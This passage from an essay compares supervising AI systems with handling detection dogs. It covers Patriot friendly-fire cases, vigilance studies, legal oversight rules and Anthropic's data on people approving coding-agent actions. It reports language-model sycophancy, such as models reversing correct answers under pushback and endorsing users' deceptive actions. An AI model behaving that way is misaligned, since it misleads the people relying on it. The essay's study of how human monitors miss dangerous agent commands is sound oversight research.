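The Nebraska rule also discards some information. In DeChant and colleagues' experiment, when the professionals' dogs missed a scent, they still sniffed its hiding place about 9.5 seconds longer than a similar spot nearby. A handler who noticed this could have caught some of the misses. Handlers could sensibly treat such a sign as a reason to search the spot again, without calling it an alert.

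Both cueing and misreporting make an alert weaker evidence. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 30% chance that a car contains drugs, and the dog alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 10% of cars without. An alert then raises the chance to 79%. But suppose the officer's suspicion affects the result, so that the team reports an alert for 95% of suspicious cars with drugs and 60% of those without. An alert then raises the chance only to about 40%. An officer who treats that alert as independent evidence counts the same suspicion twice.

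### When a stranger takes the lead

Wood wants each combat system to have a dedicated handler, and many dog handlers would find that natural. A handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that a gun fires the same for anyone, but a dog will not give 100% to a new handler because "it requires that emotional connection".

In *You Are Not My Handler!*, Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018) tested nine dogs trained for three months to find tiger droppings. Each dog worked with the woman who had trained it and with a second woman of similar experience, who had read notes on the dogs and practised with them for about half an hour. Dog and handler walked along rows of 18 bricks. Two bricks in each row held tiger droppings, nine held droppings from other animals and the rest held none. Neither handler knew which bricks held the tiger droppings.

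With the familiar handler, an average of 81% of the dogs' indications were correct, compared with 11% if they had chosen bricks at random. The handler could not smell the droppings or follow how the dogs did, so this result supports an important part of the handler argument. With the stranger, 54% were correct, although the difference between the two handlers could be due to chance. The dogs also found significantly fewer targets with the stranger and were distracted for more of the time. They improved over four sessions with the familiar handler but not with the stranger.

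Three of the dogs found none of the target samples when working with the stranger. They still scored between 98% and 100% for ignoring the wrong samples, because they hardly ever indicated anything. Similarly, a writer can avoid accepting bad suggestions by switching the checker off.

There were only two handlers, so the difference may have come from something about the women other than how familiar they were to the dogs. The dogs were also not working police dogs, and they might have settled down with the stranger after a few weeks.

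The experiment is less relevant to AI than it seems. The dogs did worse largely because they did not know the handler, whereas a recognition program works the same for everyone. In this respect, the program is more like the gun than the dog. Wood's argument depends on how well the person knows the partner, and the experiment cannot isolate that because some of the dogs had stopped working. Researchers could run a cleaner test with software by giving the same program to people who know it well and people who do not.

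### What the US Supreme Court accepted

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered when a dog's alert gives police good enough grounds to search a vehicle. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in 2006, and Wheetley's dog, Aldo, alerted at the door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs that Aldo could detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. When he later stopped Harris again, Aldo alerted at the same place, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

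Florida's supreme court ruled that Wheetley had lacked grounds for the search, partly because he had not kept full records of how often Aldo alerted when there were no drugs. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It held that a court can presume a dog's alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after controlled tests, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested its skill. Defendants can contest this, for example by arguing that the tests were too lax, asking about the dog's record in the field, or showing that the officer cued the dog.

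None of this required anyone to explain how Aldo's nose worked. The Court took roughly the reliabilist view of a track record, and added that the defendant may challenge that record.

The Court preferred controlled tests because the testers know where the drugs are. Field records can be wrong in both directions. If a dog misses drugs, the officer usually does not search and never finds out. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may be well hidden, or they may have been removed but left a smell. Wheetley thought Harris had left traces of methamphetamine on the door handle, which is plausible because Harris admitted to making it regularly.

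These are good reasons for caution about field records, but controlled tests can mislead too. In the weekly exercises, Wheetley hid the drugs himself and so knew where Aldo should alert, which means some of Aldo's excellent record could have been due to cueing. Harris's lawyers questioned whether Aldo had been given enough blind testing, but raised this too late for the Court to consider.

Before the ruling, Ensminger and Papet wanted tests that include places with no scent, as well as field records of every search and alert. They cite an Arizona dog that alerted nearly every time it sniffed a car. The police blamed lingering smells, but the trial court questioned why a dog was needed if almost every car smelled of drugs.

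Field records can also reveal problems that no certificate would. Erowid's *False Alerts* repeats figures from the Chicago Tribune, which found in 2011 that 44% of alerts to vehicles led to drugs or drug paraphernalia, with a much lower rate for Hispanic drivers. Lingering smells could explain many of the alerts where nothing was found, but they do not obviously explain the lower rate for Hispanic drivers. Officers may have cued their dogs when they were suspicious of these drivers. They may also have used the dogs on them with weaker grounds, so that fewer of their cars contained drugs to begin with. The records cannot show which explanation is true.

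The Court also assumed that police forces have a strong incentive to want accurate dogs, since inaccurate ones waste time and money. Andy Falco, a former police dog handler who now testifies for defendants, disagrees. In an NPR report republished by WSIU, he said that departments care about how many cars they stop and how much money they seize. On that view, a dog that alerts too readily is useful to them. Organisations that buy AI can have similar incentives. A lender that earns a fee on every loan may not closely check a program that approves too many.

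Even if the Court was right about dogs, it applied a low standard. Police need only a "fair probability" of finding something, and the search then shows whether they were right. Letting a weapon fire would require more than a certificate that is good enough for a car search.

### Working animals as a model for robots

Researchers were comparing robots with working animals well before Wood's article. For the US Army Research Laboratory, Billings, Schaefer and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust* (2012). Their search produced 166 articles, but they found only 22 relevant works, mostly about pets and horses. They describe much of this evidence as theoretical or anecdotal.

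Billings and colleagues found that similar factors seemed to affect trust in animals and in robots, such as predictability, performance, training and past experience. These factors would probably affect trust in people too, so we learn little about animals in particular from the overlap. The review's more useful idea is that trust has two parts, knowing how a partner will respond and trusting oneself to interpret its behaviour. The handlers in the church had up to 18 years' experience, and they may have gone wrong by trusting their own interpretation of their dogs' behaviour.

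Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams*, propose that robot designers learn from the range of things animals do in teams. Phillips, Schaefer and colleagues (2016), in *Human-animal teams as an analog for future human-robot teams*, also apply the comparison to fostering trust. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* argues that most people know animals better than robots and so are better at recognising what an animal cannot do. If a robot team resembled an animal team, people might have realistic expectations of it.

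This would help only if the robot's limits were like an animal's. A four-legged robot that runs on a language model might summarise a contract and then walk into a glass door, and experience with dogs would not prepare an owner for that. *The tail shouldn’t wag the dog* objects to the dog as a model for socially assistive robots, which are meant to help people through social contact. These robots differ greatly from Wood's combat systems, but the objection suggests that the comparison may suit only some machines.

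Researchers seem to have proposed more studies of this idea than they have carried out. Kapalo, Phillips and Fiore (2016), in *The Application And Extension Of The Human-Animal Team Model*, were still suggesting ways to test it. A direct test would train one group of robot operators the way police train dog handlers and another group from a manual, then count how many of the robot's mistakes each group caught.

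### When the partner agrees with the handler

Misreporting is more of a danger than cueing with a targeting program, because the program cannot detect what its operator hopes to see. The US Navy's inquiry into the USS Vincennes disaster found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the Iranian airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They thought they were under attack and misread the system's data.

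Language models are more like dogs, because they respond to what their users seem to believe. They tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company partly blamed training that gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Handlers make much the same mistake when they reward a dog for a false alert.

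In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. A user who does not already know the answer cannot tell which kind of change the model has made. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact figures are dated.

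Users may also enjoy agreement too much to guard against it. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments, 1,604 participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and placed more trust in the model that gave them. So a handler who judges a model by how comfortable it is to work with may come to prefer the one that is easiest to cue.

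Reading a model's written reasoning is not a dependable way to detect this, because the reasoning often omits what changed the answer, as the Anthropic experiment with hints showed.

Language models have one advantage over dogs, because a user can repeat the search without anything carrying over from the first one. A lawyer who wants to know whether a clause is valid should first ask without giving her own view. She can then ask again in two new conversations, saying in one that she thinks the clause is valid and in the other that she thinks it is not. If those two answers follow her stated opinion, she should ignore both. If all three answers agree, she can be fairly confident that she did not cue the model, although it may still be wrong about the law.

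## Supervising a system while it acts, and answering for it

People who supervise a system while it acts may have less than a minute to prevent a mistake, whereas a lawyer who suspects that a language model is just agreeing with her can spend an afternoon rephrasing her question. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and intervene before the harm is done. If she manages each of these four steps 80% of the time, given success at the ones before, she prevents only about 41% of mistakes.

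### Noticing

Most of a supervisor's time passes without anything going wrong, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing signals during long watches. In his test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and had to respond whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that, although the task had become no harder.

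Supervising a machine that usually works is harder still when the supervisor has other things to do. In 1993, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft, keeping it on course and managing its fuel, while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. People caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when its reliability alternated between high and low. People whose only job was to watch the system caught nearly all the faults it missed.

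An organisation that wants somebody to catch a machine's mistakes should therefore avoid giving that person two other jobs. But the automatic system in the experiment failed every few minutes, so people who only watched it had little time to get bored. The crew of a missile battery may wait months for a single failure. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that after American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, an Army general asked researchers how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, concluded that nobody can realistically expect such vigilance from people who monitor automated systems.

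### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot battery shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot crews deal with lower and more crowded skies, and Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode could not reliably handle ambiguous cases there. The Army at first told crews not to use it, but came to trust it after they used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

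On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how it happened. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The crew saw the symbol, so they did not fail to notice. They failed to understand what they were looking at, and they had little chance of doing so:

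- The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in its cockpit.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler form of the challenge that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
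- The computer's criteria for recognising such a missile covered types from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had taught them more about recognising threats than false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. An American investigation found that they had acted within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

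The crew would also have needed to know how likely a real missile was. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that automating the defences would have made more sense under heavy missile attack, but the coalition soon controlled the air. A larger share of alarms is false when real threats are rare, as with the classifier that looked for criminals in a crowd. A crew who knew only the system's test results therefore could not tell how much to trust an alarm.

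After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to give people more control. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Less than two weeks later, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire by itself. A launcher fired, and the missile, searching for a target that was not there, hit an American F-18 and killed the pilot.

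In this case, the supervisor noticed the alarm and made a cautious decision, but he misunderstood the state of his own system, so his precaution caused the missile to launch. An army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the recommendation was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootings mainly to how the Army and its contractors developed the software, with too little contact between the programmers and the soldiers who would use it. This fits the evidence about the Tornado well, because a more alert crew with the same equipment would still have seen the same symbol and received no reply from the aircraft. Hawley puts more weight on training and misplaced trust, but the two explanations are compatible, since the Army taught crews to trust criteria that were too broad.

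Like Wood, Hawley advises that crews learn from experience when the system is fallible, and practise on difficult cases instead of rote drills. But he reported in 2017 that Patriot operators still did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient. An army that moves its people on every couple of years cannot have the dedicated handlers Wood wants. Hawley also does not think that more human control is always better. If dozens of missiles arrive together, a crew that insists on judging each one may be overwhelmed.

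### Supervision and teaming

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) distinguishes two ways of controlling a machine. In *supervisory control*, a person plans a task, programs the machine to do it, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. People decide in advance who does what. In *human-machine teaming*, the person and the machine both contribute throughout, and the division of work changes with the situation.

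Suppose a program searches satellite images for vehicles. Under supervisory control, an analyst watches for malfunctions and takes over if one occurs. If the analyst and program work as a team, the program might report that cloud is hiding a valley and prompt the analyst to check reports from the ground. The analyst might tell the program that a convoy is due and have it search the road first. Tsamados and colleagues call the supervisor's corrections "negative control" and the team member's continual steering "positive control".

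Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervisory control tends to undermine itself. Operators who rarely take part lose track of what is happening and get out of practice, so they intervene badly, and their organisation responds by automating more. Supervisors also tend to concentrate on whether a machine is performing well and neglect whether its actions are lawful or right. They think these problems are worse with general-purpose models, which work too fast for people to follow and can behave in too many ways for anyone to list the situations that call for intervention.

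This is a good case against relying on a bored supervisor, but teaming is demanding too. Each side needs a workable picture of the task and of what the other can do. Tsamados and colleagues admit that this may be the hardest requirement for general-purpose models to meet, partly because nobody can easily interpret their inner workings, which also makes them harder to supervise. Someone who helped produce a result may also be worse at judging it than someone seeing it for the first time. An organisation could therefore use teaming to do the work and have a different person check it.

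### How people supervise coding agents

An AI agent can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, as well as produce text. Coding agents are the most widely used kind, and their makers have records of how people supervise them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action by default. Users could instead let it approve its own actions and interrupt if they saw something they disliked, which moved them from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

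Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let all the agent's actions be approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users supervise, from checking each step to stepping in when something needs correcting.

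That is plausible, but it is not the only explanation. Users who have switched off permission requests can no longer object by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt instead. Interruptions might therefore rise even if users objected no more often than before. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody measured how many of the agent's mistakes users let through. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent suits. Anthropic was studying its own product, used its own model to classify much of the data, and has an interest in showing that people can safely give the product more freedom.

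The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is some evidence of the two-way communication that teaming requires, although Anthropic notes that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

People are bad at approving every action, even though it sounds safer than interrupting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone does not show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on code in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to an automatic check, a separate program that blocks risky actions.

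| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, much like the decline on Mackworth's dial.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second safeguard. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the two seem to have missed many of the same commands.

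Anthropic published these figures while making the automatic check the default, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers' own code was also not at risk, and people may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own work. Still, the gap is so large that a more realistic test would probably still find one. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people supervise better when they make a few important decisions rather than hundreds of mostly unimportant ones, although users may reject plans over taste as well as safety.

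### Half a million lines in eleven days

In some projects, nobody could follow the agents' steps even with perfect attention. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating all 535,496 lines of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, was the only engineer supervising. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

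The finished change added just over a million lines. Reading one line a second without sleeping, Sumner would have needed about 280 hours, which is longer than the whole project took. Instead, the supervision worked like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had it write the conclusions down as a guide.
2. A trial on three files came before the other 1,445.
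3. For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote it and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning.
4. When Sumner saw something going wrong, the remedy was to change the instructions that produced the code, not the code itself. Two minutes into the full run, for example, copies of Claude began interfering with each other's unsaved work, so Sumner had the instructions forbid the commands responsible.
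5. Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks on what the program did. Sumner accepted the translation only after it had passed every test on every type of computer that Bun supports, and after confirming that the tests were really running.

This is a kind of handling, but most of the evidence that the result was right came from the tests. They could provide it because the old program had already settled what the new one should do, and because they did not depend on the language either program was written in. An officer deciding whether to attack has no known correct answer to check the decision against.

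The tests still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 that the translation introduced, all since repaired. In one, a command was inside a kind of check that Rust removes from release versions, so the program worked for the developers but failed in some cases for users. Someone reading the code could easily have missed the fault too, because the line looked almost the same in both languages. The new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one. Claude Code has run on the translated Bun since 17 June, and Willison (2026) observes that hardly anyone noticed.

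Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account comes from someone with an interest in the project's success. But the code is public and many people use it, which makes a serious failure hard to hide. Although no person read every line, Sumner is clearly answerable for the result, because he chose the method, set the standard for acceptance and decided to merge the code.

### The responsibility gap

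It is less clear who should answer for a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap":

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns from experience can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict.
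3. So for some of what such a machine does, nobody has enough knowledge and control to be fairly held responsible.

Matthias thought that society must either give up these machines or accept that nobody will be to blame for some of the harm they cause.

Wood replies by assigning responsibility in advance: "an AI's handler is responsible for what the AI does". On this view, machines do not act in any moral sense but only carry out processes that people choose to start. If a dog bites someone, we ask why its handler took off the muzzle, and we can ask a similar question about a weapon.

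Appointing a handler settles who must make the decision, report what happened and see that somebody fixes the fault. But Matthias's problem is whether blaming the handler would be fair, and an army cannot make it fair just by appointing someone. Wood's reply works best if we blame handlers for their own decision rather than for everything that follows from it. An officer who knows that a weapon mistakes hoes for rifles and launches it over farmland deserves blame, even though she could not predict which farmer it would shoot. If she was careful and the weapon fails in a way that no test had revealed, she may deserve none. The army can still owe the victims compensation, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody expected.

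That leaves a smaller responsibility gap than Matthias feared. The people who chose how much testing to do, or who fielded a weapon knowing how little they understood it, also made decisions that we can judge. Some harm may still be nobody's fault, as is true of bridges and medicines.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that people take too much blame when automated systems fail. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person absorbs blame in a way that protects the system and the company behind it. It is usually the operator, who was closest to the accident but may have had little control over it.

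The officer in the F-18 case fits this description fairly well. The board wanted to reprimand him for failing to stop a missile already in flight, after the Army had trained people to trust the system and left it in a mode where making it ready caused it to fire. It would have been easier to defend criticizing him for not knowing which mode his batteries were in, since a supervisor ought to know that. Even then, the Army would share the blame for a procedure that made the mistake so easy.

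The Uber crash described earlier is harder to judge. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but in 2023 the employee in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, though investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. The employee could reasonably bear some of the blame, but she looks like a crumple zone because the company faced no criminal consequences.

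Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks the law often encourages this. In a 2022 paper, Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, as the evidence on overrides and monitoring suggests. In Green's view, the policies can therefore make a bad algorithm look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human who signs off its decisions. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

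Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review this before the agency goes ahead. Green does not conclude that people should be taken out of the process. The proposal seems right where an agency can test its oversight. It could plant mistakes among the algorithm's outputs and count how many its staff catch, as Anthropic's researchers did with dangerous commands. An agency whose staff caught 14% would have to find a better safeguard. The evidence would be weaker for rare emergencies, because staff who do frequent drills are more alert than staff who have waited a year for an alarm.

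### What fair blame requires, and what the law provides

A handler should take the blame for a system's mistake only if at least three things are true. She needs to know how the system tends to fail and what state it is in. She needs enough time to use that knowledge, either before the operation or during it. And she needs the authority to refuse without being punished for it by her employer. Where one of these is missing, some of the blame belongs to whoever failed to provide it. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but their training and equipment did not give them the knowledge they needed, and they had only about a minute.

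Two legal texts deal with part of this. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit or screen job applicants. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Article 14 of the AI Act |
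| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Requires training, realistic testing and an "appropriate understanding" of the technology | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias |
| Time | Weapons must allow for termination, but no minimum time to decide | Overseers must be able to stop the system, but no minimum time to decide |
| Authority to refuse | Operators must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, but get no separate right to refuse a lawful order | Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and Article 26 requires the organisation to give them the authority |

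Both texts cover knowledge reasonably well, at least as written. The directive's central requirement is that people can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much to whoever decides what is appropriate. Wood notes that the directive also does not explain how personnel should acquire their understanding, and offers the handler approach as one way to do so. For decades, Patriot crews worked under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined it, and that officials considered it met even if it meant little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

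Time is the weakest point in both. A stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell within a minute whether to press it. The directive also exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need, though their supervisors have the least time. The exemption has good military reasons, but it means that the people who set the system's criteria and choose its mode must exercise most of the real control before the battle. The problem is spreading beyond missile defence. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

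The AI Act does more to protect the authority to refuse. A clerk who oversees a credit-scoring program must be able to set its score aside, and the bank must ensure she has the competence, training and authority to do so. But a bank could comply and still expect her to approve several hundred scores a day. Telling her to stay aware of automation bias may not help much, since a person can know about the bias and still miss the program's mistakes.

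Article 14's requirements do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The American rules are also changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, in a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement.

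Shorter testing would take away knowledge of the weapon that a handler cannot easily gain in the field. If the Pentagon also expected her to answer for the weapon's mistakes, she would take more of the blame while having less of the knowledge that makes it fair to blame her.
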